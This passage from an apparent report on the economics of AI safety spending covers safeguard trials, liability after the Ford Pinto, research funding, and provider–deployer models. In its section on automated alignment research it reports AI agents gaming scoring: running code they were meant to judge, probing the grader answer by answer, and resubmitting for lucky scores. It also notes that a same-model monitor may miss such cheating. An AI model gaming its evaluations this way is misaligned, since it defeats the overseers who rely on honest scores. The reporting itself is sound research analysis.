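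AI firms could run similar studies at low cost, since they already use A/B tests to see which version of a product people prefer. A trial that gives a safeguard to a random half of customers can measure harm as well as sales. A firm could also add a new monitor to a random half of its internal agents and keep the existing monitor on all of them. It could have people review a random sample of the sessions that its monitors did not flag, to estimate how much the monitors miss.

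Common faults are much easier to study this way than rare disasters. Suppose agents take a forbidden but minor action in one of every 1,000 tasks, and a monitor halves that rate. A trial with about 47,000 independent tasks in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect a fall from 10% to 5% in the yearly chance of a serious incident, researchers would need about 435 firm-years in each group, but there are only a handful of leading AI firms.

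The groups also have to be separate. If a filter protects only half of a firm's accounts, attackers may move to the other half, which makes the filter look better than it is. If attackers don't know which accounts have the filter, they may give up on both halves, which makes it look worse than it is. The firm can reduce these problems by assigning whole organisations or regions to each group.

### Written trade-offs and the Ford Pinto

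A firm may avoid these calculations because it fears how they would look in court. The best-known warning is the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. In the popular story, Ford calculated that compensating burn victims would cost less than an $11 repair to each car. MacCoun repeats a version of this story in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*.

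The legal scholar Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the story misdescribes the memo behind it. Ford staff wrote the memo in 1973 for the federal road-safety regulator, which was considering a rule on fuel leaks in cars that roll over. It covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks, not the Pinto in particular, and did not estimate what Ford would pay in lawsuits. Ford staff estimated that meeting the rule would cost $11 per vehicle, or $137.5 million in total, and would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires, which they valued at $49.5 million in total.

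The memo valued each death at $200,000, a figure from the regulator. At about $690,000 per death, the benefits would have equalled the costs. A reviewer should look for any assumption that decides the result by itself, as this one did, and check its source.

In the most famous Pinto trial, in 1978, the judge did not let the jury see the memo. The jurors saw other internal documents about the cost of protecting fuel tanks and awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. The popular story is therefore wrong about the memo, but Ford did weigh the cost of safer tanks.

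Other carmakers had similar trouble. Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* describes a 1999 jury award of $4.8 billion against General Motors, which had analysed the costs of burn injuries and design changes. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler over a door latch that would have cost 50 cents per vehicle to replace, plus $100,000 for tools. Courts later reduced the first award and overturned the second.

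Viscusi (2000) tested whether a company's cost-benefit analysis itself makes jurors harsher by giving almost 500 people eligible for jury service different versions of a case about a car company. In every version, the company knew about an electrical fault that caused ten burn deaths a year and did not fix it. When the company had first done a cost-benefit analysis, the median punitive award was ten times higher, and the geometric mean, an average less affected by very large awards, was one and a half times higher. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (Feigenson, 2003) reviews these results.

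When the company's analysis valued a life at $4 million instead of $800,000, the median jury award against it nearly tripled, probably because the larger number gave jurors a higher starting point.

The experiment is weaker evidence than the tenfold difference suggests. Feigenson points out that the main result was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and that ExxonMobil partly funded the wider research project. Some participants may have been thinking of the Pinto, or may have assumed that the company was comparing lives only with its profits. Judges may also be less harsh than jurors. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk.

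Still, a cautious manager who knows these cases has a reason to discuss risks only by phone, or to write "low" instead of "1%". The board then can't check the estimate, and nobody can compare it with what happened later. A firm with no record of its reasoning may also struggle to show a court that it took care.

In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi (2012) accepts that analysing a risk makes a company "very vulnerable", but he thinks firms should do it. He argues that society needs them to compare the costs and benefits of safety, and that courts should judge a firm's decision rather than the fact that it did the analysis.

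Analysis can also benefit the firm itself. If it leads the illustrative firm to raise its safety budget from $50 million to $108 million, the firm's net benefit rises by $34 million a year. Suppose a third of incidents lead to punitive damages, and the written analysis raises those damages from $100 million to $1 billion. Expected punitive damages then rise from about $1.7 million to $10.5 million a year, which still leaves the firm about $25 million a year better off. If the analysis doesn't change the budget, the firm takes on the added legal risk and gains nothing.

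How a firm writes the analysis can also affect its defense in court. Chrysler's opponents accused it of comparing the cost of a repair with the cost of lawsuits and bad publicity, which is roughly what a calculation of private return does. A firm can include the harm to other people and record which safer options it considered and why it rejected them. This may not persuade a jury, but it gives the firm's lawyers better evidence to present than a comparison of deaths with profits.

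### Short horizons and relabelled product work

Managers may leave out benefits that arrive after they have moved on. The testing laboratory in the earlier example gained the firm $24 million over three years at a 10% discount rate. A manager whose bonus depends on the first two years would calculate a loss of $28.5 million and cancel the laboratory. A reviewer can spot this by comparing the period in the calculation with the expected life of the safeguard.

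Product deadlines make the problem worse. More than a dozen AI professionals told CNBC in 2025 that Meta, Google and OpenAI had shifted towards products at the expense of research and safety checks. Many were critics and some were anonymous, so their accounts are evidence of pressure on staff but don't measure how much safety work the firms dropped.

A firm can also make its safety budget look larger by relabelling ordinary product work. The disputed staff counts at the leading laboratories show how easily this can happen. Suppose the illustrative firm reports $108 million of new safety spending, but $40 million of it is for reliability work the firm was already doing. The original 10% chance of an incident already reflects that work. Only $68 million is new, so the chance falls to 4.2% instead of 3.2%, and the avoided loss is $288 million instead of $342 million.

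A firm has probably relabelled product work as safety work if its safety budget rises, its product budget falls by a similar amount and the same people keep doing the same work. A reviewer can ask the firm to recalculate last year's safety spending using this year's definition. If the increase disappears, it came entirely from relabelling.

### A short checklist

- Which risks have no number, and how likely would each have to be to reverse the decision?
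- Did any expert testers object, and who answered them?
- Did safety also improve in real use and on tests that the training team had never seen?
- How does the firm know what would have happened without the safeguard?
- Which single assumption would reverse the result if it changed, and where did it come from?
- Could the firm have stopped an outside reviewer from publishing bad findings?
- Does the firm report the net benefit as well as the return ratio, which favours small budgets?
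- Does the calculation cover the whole life of the safeguard?
- How much of the safety budget would the firm have spent anyway to improve its products?

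## Choosing between safeguards and long-term safety research

A firm with a fixed safety budget has to decide how to divide it between safeguards and long-term research. For example, $10 million can buy a filter that starts working next month or fund research that may produce nothing for years. The filter usually has the higher expected private return, because the firm benefits sooner and shares less of the benefit with rivals.

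### Four kinds of safety work

The entries in this table are rough judgements, and individual projects can differ.

| Work | How soon it pays | How surely | How much rivals gain | Effect on capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and monitoring | Weeks | Fairly surely, for known faults | Little | Slightly negative |
| Pre-release tests | At the next launch | Fairly surely, if managers act on the results | Some, if the firm publishes the tests | Small |
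| Interpretability | Years, occasionally sooner | Uncertain | A lot, if published | Sometimes positive |
| Alignment theory | Many years | Very uncertain | Nearly as much as the firm itself | Hard to predict |

Filters can pay very quickly. With a new filter, Anthropic had Fable 5 back on sale within three weeks of the government's ban.

Interpretability research usually takes longer to produce practical results. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues traced models' refusals of harmful requests to a single direction in their internal activity. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that edited this direction to make a small model harder to trick. The finding was put to this use within two years, which is fast for basic research.

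Alignment theory includes questions such as how to elicit a model's knowledge when nobody can check its answers. Paul Christiano and colleagues posed that problem in 2021, and Chen and colleagues still list it among the tasks that are hard to supervise. The longer such research takes to prevent losses, the less it is worth today. At a discount rate of 20%, avoiding $100 million of losses a year from now is worth $83 million today, but avoiding the same losses ten years from now is worth only $16 million.

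Safety work that also makes models more capable has a higher private return, as InstructGPT showed, but it may be worth less to society. *When is AI safety research harmful* points out that such work makes firms more likely to deploy a model, which is dangerous if they wrongly believe it is safe. A firm that ranks projects by private return will therefore tend to choose safety work that improves its products, even when other work would prevent more harm.

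### Why firms underfund research that others can use

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives three reasons why firms spend too little on research. Research is risky, the firm that pays for it can keep only part of its value, and knowledge costs very little to reuse.

Knowledge is also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge it until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. A laboratory that wanted to sell a rival a better way of detecting deceptive answers would have to explain much of the method before the rival agreed to pay. Arrow expected the shortfall in investment to be worst for basic research, because its results mostly feed into other research and are even harder to charge for.

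The economist Richard Nelson had reached a similar conclusion in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), arguing that private firms will do too little research if it is worth more to society than to whoever pays for it. He later wrote in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"* that the range of inventions a piece of basic research makes possible is unpredictable but often large, so he wanted the results to be public.

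Suppose a research programme would double α, the productivity of the illustrative firm's safety spending, from 0.02 to 0.04. The firm's net benefit would rise from $234 million to $301 million a year, so it should pay no more than about $67 million a year for the programme. If four rivals in the same position could use the results for free, the five firms together would gain more than $330 million a year. A programme costing $100 million a year would therefore be a good investment for the group, even though any firm that funded it alone would spend more than it gained.

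OpenAI's work on weak-to-strong supervision is an example of safety research that a competitor later used. In 2023, its Superalignment team published a study of how a weak model could train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. Jan Leike later left for Anthropic, which published a study in April 2026 that started from OpenAI's method and listed him as an author. Arrow named staff moving between firms as one way knowledge spreads, so keeping the results secret would have only partly protected OpenAI.

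Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, studied 800,000 corporate publications from 1980 to 2015 and the patents that cited them. They found that firms produced more research when they used it in their own inventions and less when rivals used it. An earlier draft (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) found that citations by rivals had grown faster than citations by the firms themselves. Use by rivals may discourage AI laboratories less when the research concerns safety, because a rival that uses a safety method doesn't always take sales from the laboratory that invented it.

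### Why a firm may publish anyway

Publishing can help a firm hire. Researchers build their careers on published work, so a firm that forbids publishing may have to pay them more. Publishing also lets outsiders check the firm's claims, which makes its reputation for safety more believable.

Shared standards can also give a firm a better chance of being paid for a safer model, because buyers can compare models if several firms adopt the same tests. Anthropic used Petri, an open-source tool that tests models in simulated conversations, and released the software that ran its automated safety research so that other developers could use it to align their models.

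A firm may also want to protect itself from a rival's accident, because governments may respond by restricting other firms too, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.6. Suppose these restrictions would cost a firm $2 billion after a serious accident at a rival. If publishing a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of such an accident from 5% to 4%, publication is worth $20 million a year to the firm. It should publish if it would lose less than that in yearly sales from rivals using the safeguard. Firms therefore have reason to share methods that only prevent accidents and to keep secret those that also improve the product.

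Firms that take part in open research may be quicker to use other people's findings. Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi found that the average private return from using public science is small, since rivals can use it too, but higher for the first firm to use it. Firms that did research themselves were much more likely to be first. This doesn't prove that doing research made them faster, because firms with good scientists may both do research and use public science early.

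### Research as an option

A firm can fund a research project in stages, starting with a small study and stopping if the results are bad. This makes research similar to a financial option, which gives its owner the right to buy something later but no obligation to do so.

Suppose a firm can spend $20 million now for a 25% chance of finding a method that would prevent $400 million of losses. Putting the method into use would cost a further $100 million. If the firm can stop when the research fails, the project's value is:

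25% × ($400M − $100M) − $20M = $55M

If it has to commit the full $120 million at once, the value is:

25% × $400M − $120M = −$20M

The $75 million difference comes from the 75% chance that the research fails and the firm avoids spending $100 million. With the right to stop, the project is worth funding if its chance of success is above 6.7%, compared with 30% without that right. A firm that counts the full cost of every project from the start will therefore reject some research that is worth funding.

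The right to stop also makes projects with a small chance of a large payoff more attractive. If the method had only a 12.5% chance of success but would prevent $800 million of losses, the expected avoided loss would still be $100 million. But the project would be worth $67.5 million instead of $55 million, because the firm would be half as likely to pay the $100 million cost.

Arrow recommended starting with a wide variety of studies and dropping the less promising ones as information comes in. In the example, the firm could pay several teams $20 million each to look for the method at the same time. If their chances are independent and the firm needs only one success, the value changes like this:

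| Teams | Chance of at least one success | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | $55M |
| 2 | 44% | $91M |
| 4 | 68% | $125M |
| 5 | 76% | $129M |
| 6 | 82% | $127M |

Five teams are best, even though the firm expects most of them to fail.

These values assume that the firm can tell when a project has failed. If half of the failed projects looked like successes, the firm would waste another $37.5 million on average, cutting the value of a single project from $55 million to $17.5 million. It would also trust a safeguard that didn't work. A firm can usually tell within weeks whether a filter stops a known attack, but it may have no such test for a theory about future systems.

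### What AI-run research costs

AI agents can now do some safety research themselves, which lowers the cost of each attempt. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the weak-to-strong problem. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They were scored on the share of the performance gap they recovered. If the weak teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong student would get 80% after training on correct answers, a student that reaches 75% after training by the weak teacher has recovered three-quarters of the gap.

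Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97%. Their work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 an hour.

The saving is smaller than the hourly rate suggests. At the $150 an hour Anthropic paid researchers in a later study, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost about $16,800, which is close to the agents' total bill. For similar money, the agents got a much better result than the people did, at least on this test.

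The result didn't carry over well to a commercial model. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics but 47% on coding, while the next best made coding worse. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 produced no statistically significant gain. The summary says that this trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it used one that had recovered 78% of the gap, so the method that recovered 97% may not have been tested at that scale.

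The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some ran the code they were supposed to judge, and others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it found. It also said it had deliberately chosen a problem unusually well suited to automation, with a single objective score. The $18,000 doesn't include the staff time spent building the tests, making them harder to cheat on and checking the results.

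In August 2026, Chen and colleagues extended the approach to ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the published research, then spent up to 48 hours trying ways to retrain a small model. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. They also improved results on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

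The researchers compared the agents with 28 people experienced in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the people worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people had one attempt each and never saw how it scored, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck raised their score. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

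They estimated that the agents cost about $4 an hour and the people $150. The $4 covers only the use of Claude, while the $22 in April also included training the models, so the two figures don't show that automated research became 80% cheaper in four months. At $4 an hour, five agents working for 6.4 hours each would cost about $130, and a graphics processor for each, at the $3 an hour assumed earlier, would add about $100. A person who used the full eight hours cost $1,200.

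A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these involved resubmitting the same model hoping for a lucky score, and none became a reported result. The monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so it might miss cheating that the agents would also fail to recognise.

The study included one test on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which then had a safety score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. However, Sonnet 5 was improving the model on the same kind of Petri audit that produced the score. Chen and colleagues also measured only ten faults and did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

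Agents can work this way only on faults that somebody has learned to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that many alignment research tasks have results that are hard to check. Automated research on these tasks could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. Research with such errors corresponds to the failed projects that look like successes in the option example.

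The best research plan depends on how much each attempt costs. If each team in the example cost $2 million instead of $20 million, the firm should fund 13 teams, with a 98% chance that at least one succeeds. That figure assumes the attempts are independent, but the agents' attempts are far from independent. In the August study, 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy used the same published technique, so 13 teams of agents might be little more likely to succeed than two or three. Starting each agent in a different direction helped a lot in April, but in August agents did no better when they started from human ideas.

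The agents also relied on other people's research. In a trial on sycophancy, they closed 29.4% of the gap with a review of published work and 20.7% without it, though each version was run only once. If firms published less, their own automated research might suffer.

Wen and colleagues hope that agents will free people to work on vaguer and riskier problems. But a firm guided by private return might instead focus on measurable problems, because automation makes only those cheaper to solve.

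### Whether outside money replaces a firm's own

Charities, governments and universities also pay for safety research. According to an argument from September 2026, much of this money may achieve very little if the work is commercially useful. A firm spends on safety until another dollar would earn more elsewhere. If an outsider supplies something the firm would have bought, the firm can spend less on safety and more on making its models more capable.

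The illustrative firm's best budget is $108 million. If a charity gives it $30 million of safeguards that it would otherwise have bought, the firm should cut its own spending to $78 million. Total spending stays at $108 million and the chance of an incident stays at 3.2%, so the charity has in effect given $30 million to the shareholders.

The Hugging Face attack alarmed firms and governments and increased safety spending, so outside work that prevents smaller incidents might also reduce the pressure for stronger measures. This effect is hard to measure, and leaving faults in place to keep people worried would harm whoever the next incident hits.

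Outside work has a different effect if it makes the firm's own spending more productive. Suppose a charity pays for research that doubles the illustrative firm's α from 0.02 to 0.04. The firm cuts its budget from $108 million to $87 million, but the chance of an incident still falls from 3.2% to 2.2%. If α instead doubled from 0.004 to 0.008, the firm would raise its budget from $104 million to $125 million, because safety spending that was barely worthwhile would become a better investment.

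Firms adopted direct preference optimisation almost at once. Researchers at Stanford University published it in 2023 as a simpler way to train a model on people's preferences, without the separate reward model that InstructGPT needed, and Meta used it for Llama 3 within a year. Firms wanted better training methods anyway, so one of them might soon have found something similar, but it might have kept the method secret. Stanford made it available to every firm at the same time. The outside money bought an earlier and wider release, even if it replaced some corporate research.

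Research on AI control is a better example of outside work that came first. In 2023 Greenblatt and colleagues at the non-profit Redwood Research tested ways of monitoring a model that might try to cause harm. AI agents could do little damage then, so firms had much less commercial reason to pay for such work than they did after the summer of 2026. Redwood is therefore unlikely to have replaced a project the firms were about to fund, though the early date doesn't prove that today's monitors depend on its research.

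A firm also can't fully replace an independent review with its own. When METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", the finding was useful partly because METR didn't work for the company.

Evidence from other industries suggests that the effect of outside work on firms' own research depends on the type of work. In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) studied how established US firms respond to publicly funded science. To separate cause from coincidence, they used changes in federal research budgets caused by the political make-up of congressional subcommittees. They found that inventions from universities and public institutes replaced corporate inventions and reduced firms' demand for their own research. People trained by universities helped firms innovate, while abstract knowledge alone had little or no effect.

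If AI safety is similar, paying for ready-made filters carries a high risk of displacement, and training researchers carries a lower one. Theory is unlikely to displace anything, but firms may ignore it until somebody turns it into a usable method. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) is more optimistic about open exploratory research and emphasises how it complements and guides firms' applied work. AI agents that read the literature before every project might strengthen that link, since they can try a published idea for a few dollars.

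Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes safety research moving out of universities and into AI companies and well-funded non-profits. As companies take on more of this research, a funder has to keep checking what they would do without help. A grant to build a monitor for coding agents might have been a good one in 2023, but by late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were paying for their own monitors.

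## How suppliers and their customers share the return

For many AI products, one firm (the provider) supplies the model and another (the deployer) builds it into a product. When the provider makes its model safer, the deployer can spend less on safety, as the illustrative firm did when a charity gave it safeguards. Unlike the charity, the provider wants to be paid, so its return depends on how much more it can charge for the safer model.

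*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) uses legal assistants as an example. Harvey and Thomson Reuters train OpenAI's models further on their own legal data and sell the results to lawyers. For CoCounsel, one of these assistants, a team of lawyers and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 legal questions. Both the model's provider and the company that deploys it can make an assistant less likely to invent a court ruling, but each would prefer the other to pay for it.

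### Who pays for an accident

The deployer often pays for ordinary errors. In November 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement fare after booking. Airline staff later told him he couldn't. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him for the mistake.

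Contracts tend to protect the provider. According to data in Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability, but only 38% cap the customer's. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) found that providers' terms don't cover ordinary users against infringement claims, despite what some well-known providers suggest in public.

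A provider can still lose a lot from a serious incident, as Anthropic did when the US government blocked Fable 5. But for everyday mistakes, a reasonable simplification is that the deployer bears the whole loss.

### A model of the supply chain

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, makes that assumption in a model with one provider and several competing deployers. The firms act in this order:

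1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give its model.
2. It bargains with each deployer separately over a fee. A deployer that refuses the deal goes without AI.
3. Each deployer chooses how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The deployers choose how much to produce, and prices adjust until everything sells.

The provider loses nothing when an accident happens, so safety training pays only if it leads to higher fees.

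A deployer's cost for each unit it sells, before fees, is:

cost per unit = a + b/N^β

Here N is the total amount of safety training behind the deployer's product, and a is what each unit would cost with a perfectly trained model. The extra cost of accidents when N is 1 is b, and β measures how quickly training reduces that cost. The formula has the same form as one of the curves in the Gordon–Loeb model, although Tsoy takes it from research on how AI models improve with more data.

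The total, N, has two parts:

N = k + n^ρ

The deployer's own amount of training is k, and the provider's is n, which includes the one unit of safety the model starts with. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's training transfers to the deployer's work. General examples fit the product less well than the deployer's records do. If ρ is 0.5, for example, 25 units from the provider are worth only five of the deployer's own (25^0.5 = 5), but they help every deployer at once.

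Suppose a deployer's profit falls by A dollars when its cost per unit rises by one dollar. Imperfect training then costs it Ab/N^β in profit. One more unit of training reduces that loss by about βAb/N^(β+1), so the deployer should keep training until this saving equals λ, the cost of a unit of its own training. Solving for N gives its target:

target = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The deployer adds enough safety to bring what the provider has already supplied up to the target. If the provider supplies more, the deployer adds that much less, and total safety stays the same. Total safety rises only when the provider's contribution alone exceeds the target, in which case the deployer adds nothing.

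The illustrative firm's $108 million budget follows from the same formula. Its curve has β = 1, bA = $500 million and λ = $50 million, so its target is √10, or about 3.16 units. It starts with one unit and buys the other 2.16 for $108 million. If a provider's training contributed two units instead of one, the firm would cut its own spending to $58 million, and its chance of an incident would still be 3.2%.

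The provider's extra work has saved the firm $50 million. A provider's bargaining power is the share of the gain from a deal that it can obtain, so with a bargaining power of 0.5, this provider can raise its fee by $25 million.

### An example with ten deployers

Suppose a provider serves ten deployers, ρ is 0.5 and the provider's bargaining power is 0.5. A unit of training costs every firm $1 million. Each deployer pays a subscription, which is a fixed fee plus the cost of running the model. Each deployer has a target of ten units (for example, because β is 1 and bA is $100 million).

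If the provider supplies n units, it saves each deployer √n units of training. The ten deployers together save $10 million × √n, and the provider receives half of that in fees. Its profit is highest when n is 6.25. If the deployers still aim for ten units, the joint profit of all 11 firms is highest when n is 25.

| | Provider's choice | Best for joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's training, n | 6.25 | 25 |
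| Its value to each deployer, √n | 2.5 | 5 |
| Each deployer's own training | 7.5 | 5 |
| Total for each product | 10 | 10 |
| Provider's cost | $5.25M | $24M |
| Ten deployers' training costs | $75M | $50M |
| Total training cost | $80.25M | $74M |

The provider pays for one unit less than n because the first unit is already in the model.

The provider lacks an incentive to train more because the deployers keep part of the savings as profit. At 6.25 units, another $1 million of training would save the deployers about $2 million. The provider would receive half of that, which just covers its cost, so it stops there. Going to 25 units would cost the provider another $18.75 million and bring in only $12.5 million in extra fees, while the deployers would keep the other $12.5 million in savings.

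The deployers could afford to pay for the extra training. If each deployer gave the provider another $1 million, the provider would be $3.75 million better off than at 6.25 units, and the deployers together would gain $2.5 million. But each deployer negotiates alone, after the provider has paid for the training. A deployer that refuses to contribute gets the safer model anyway, so it has no reason to offer the money.

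The final products are equally safe in both columns of the table. In this example, the provider's low investment wastes $6.25 million on duplicated training but doesn't cause more accidents. It would make the products less safe if the deployers stopped adding their own training.

### Fees and competition

Tsoy finds that the provider invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges per token (a small piece of text that a model reads or writes). A token fee raises the deployer's cost per sale, so the deployer sells less and loses business to its rivals. If the deployers' products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from unrelated to identical), each dollar of token fees reduces a deployer's profit by about $1.23, so the deployer agrees only to a lower fee. The provider then receives about 41% of the saving instead of 50% and cuts its training from 6.25 units to 4.1.

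Competition between deployers can both raise and lower safety. It raises safety because a deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so each deployer trains more than would maximize the industry's joint profit. With products of the same moderate similarity, $3 of every $4 a deployer gains from lower costs comes from its rivals. If all 11 firms could agree on a level of safety, they would choose five units, half of what they choose when they compete.

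The joint-profit figure is a poor goal for society because it leaves out the effects on customers. Counting customers' gains from cheaper products raises the best total to about 9.7 units. If accidents also caused customers uncompensated harm equal to what they cost deployers, and training reduced both losses equally, the best total would be about 13.2. Competition then produces too little safety, even though it produces twice what the firms would choose together.

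Competition also reduces each deployer's sales, which gives each deployer less reason to invest. With 20 deployers in the example instead of ten, the total for each product falls from ten units to 7.7. With about 27, it falls to 6.7, and the provider does all the training. Adding more deployers beyond that makes the provider's investment more worthwhile, so the total rises again, but never above about 7.1.

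Qian and colleagues studied product quality in general, using an economic model with two deployers. They found that lower prices can weaken deployers' incentive to train an AI model further. In their model, policies that promoted competition on quality always helped consumers, while policies that promoted price competition helped only when computing or data preparation was expensive. Helping buyers compare safety may therefore work better than pushing prices down, if buyers can judge safety well enough for deployers to compete on it.

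### Minimum standards, fines and subsidies

Applied to the example with ten deployers, Tsoy's formulas give these results:

| Policy | Provider's training, n | Each deployer's own training | Total for each product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Products must have at least 12 units | 6.25 | 9.5 | 12 |
| Provider must supply at least 25 units | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| Fines that double b | 6.25 | 11.6 | 14.1 |
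| Subsidy for half of deployers' training | 1.6 | 12.9 | 14.1 |
| Subsidy for half of provider's training | 25 | 5 | 10 |

A minimum standard for the finished product has no effect below ten units, because the deployers already exceed it. Above ten, they do the extra training themselves, which makes products safer but reduces their profits. If the standard is too strict, they may stop using AI.

A standard for the provider's model saves money at levels too low to make the finished products safer. A standard of 25 units removes the duplicated training, though the provider loses $6.25 million. The products become safer only if the standard is above 100 units, where the provider's contribution exceeds ten. At that level, the provider may be close to leaving the market. If using AI were worth $30 million to each deployer before accident and training costs, the provider would make a $1 million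 profit at 100 units and a loss at 102.

There may be other reasons to regulate the provider. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that some problems, such as a model repeating sensitive training data, are easier to fix once in the model than separately in every product. The EU's AI Act, which the paper discusses, divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers. Under the Act, a deployer is whoever uses a finished system, so a company like Harvey would normally count as a system provider.

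Fines make accidents more expensive, so deployers raise their safety target. The provider doesn't change how much work it does while deployers still train, because its work saves them the same amount of training as before. Subsidising the deployers' training also raises their target, but the provider then does less, because the training its work replaces is now cheaper.

A subsidy for half of the provider's costs makes up for the half of the benefit that it can't collect in fees. With the subsidy, the provider chooses exactly 25 units, and the government spends $12 million. Tsoy suggests that the government could recover part of a subsidy by taxing the firms that benefit. In the example, the firms save only $6.25 million in training costs overall, but the subsidy is a transfer to them, so they could repay all $12 million and still be better off.

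Making the provider liable for accidents doesn't always increase investment. If a law only moves part of the existing liability from the deployers to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover the cost, and investment and profits stay the same. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that the firms' contract can affect who bears the liability, so they may also undo such a law themselves. Adding new liability encourages training but makes AI less profitable. If training can't prevent most of the accidents, the lower profits can outweigh the extra incentive and lead the firms to invest less.

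### Where the model applies

Tsoy's results apply to ordinary errors, such as bad advice or offensive answers, which become steadily rarer with more training. They don't cover catastrophes, so the formula may not describe the illustrative firm's main risk, the rare $41 billion incident, even though it reproduces the firm's budget. An agent that breaks out of a test environment may exploit a fault that more training examples wouldn't fix, and the provider would bear much of the loss.

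Tsoy models a single provider but argues that rivals or free open-weight models would lower its fees without changing how much it invests, as long as switching is costly for deployers. This argument leaves out the race to release models first, which can also reduce safety work.

In the main model, all deployers are alike and none can use AI to drive the others out. In practice, a large bank and a small start-up might want very different amounts of safety training. A bank can also negotiate its fee, while a start-up usually has to accept the list price. A provider that charges everyone the same price gains from safety mainly by attracting more customers.

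The policy results also assume perfect enforcement. In practice an auditor can't measure a product's safety as precisely as the model requires. Deployers might train for the auditor's test, in which case a standard of 12 units could produce much less than 12 units of safety.

### When a weak rule makes products less safe

In Tsoy's model a minimum standard never reduces total safety, but Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that it can, using a model with one provider and one deployer. The provider first brings the AI model to some level of safety, and the deployer can then raise it. They split the revenue, which increases with the safety of the final product. In their basic example, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, the firms share the revenue equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

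Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, bringing it to 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue from safety and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the deployer to reach a safety level of at least 0.4, which is below the product's current level of 0.5. The provider can stop adding safety, because the deployer has to reach 0.4 anyway. The provider then receives 0.2 in revenue and spends nothing, so it is better off. The product's safety falls to 0.4, and the deployer's profit from safety falls to 0.04.

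In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. Below 0.375, the provider would lose more revenue than it saves. Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak minimum reduces safety whenever costs rise with the square of investment and, without regulation, both firms would invest in both safety and performance.

Rules for both firms can avoid the problem. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the deployer must reach 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit from it rises to 0.25. Both firms would have preferred this outcome, but neither could trust the other to do its part.

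The two models disagree because their deployers respond differently when the provider does less. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, each unit of safety brings in the same revenue, and the deployer's cost depends only on how much safety it adds. Without a minimum standard, the deployer therefore adds 0.25 whatever the provider has done. If the provider does less, the product is less safe and the provider loses revenue. A minimum standard protects the provider from part of that loss by forcing the deployer to make up the shortfall.

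In Tsoy's model, deployers make up the shortfall without a rule requiring it, because each unit of training prevents fewer accidents than the one before and they aim for a fixed total. A provider that does less also has to accept lower fees, because deployers then have to train more. In the other model, the firms agree on revenue shares before they invest, so the deployer can't pass its extra cost back to the provider. Letting them negotiate those shares did not prevent the problem.

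Tsoy attributes the different result partly to competition between deployers. But a single deployer with the same kind of target would also fill the gap, so the shape of the costs and the timing of the negotiations probably matter more than competition.

Neither paper tests its model on data from real firms. A regulator could test the models by checking what deployers did after a provider changed its own safety training. If they adjusted their own safety work to compensate, a weak standard for deployers is unlikely to do harm. If they carried on as before, the regulator should set a standard for the provider too.

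## How competition changes the return

Safety work that slows a firm down costs the firm more when it has a close rival, because some customers will go to the rival in the meantime and stay there.

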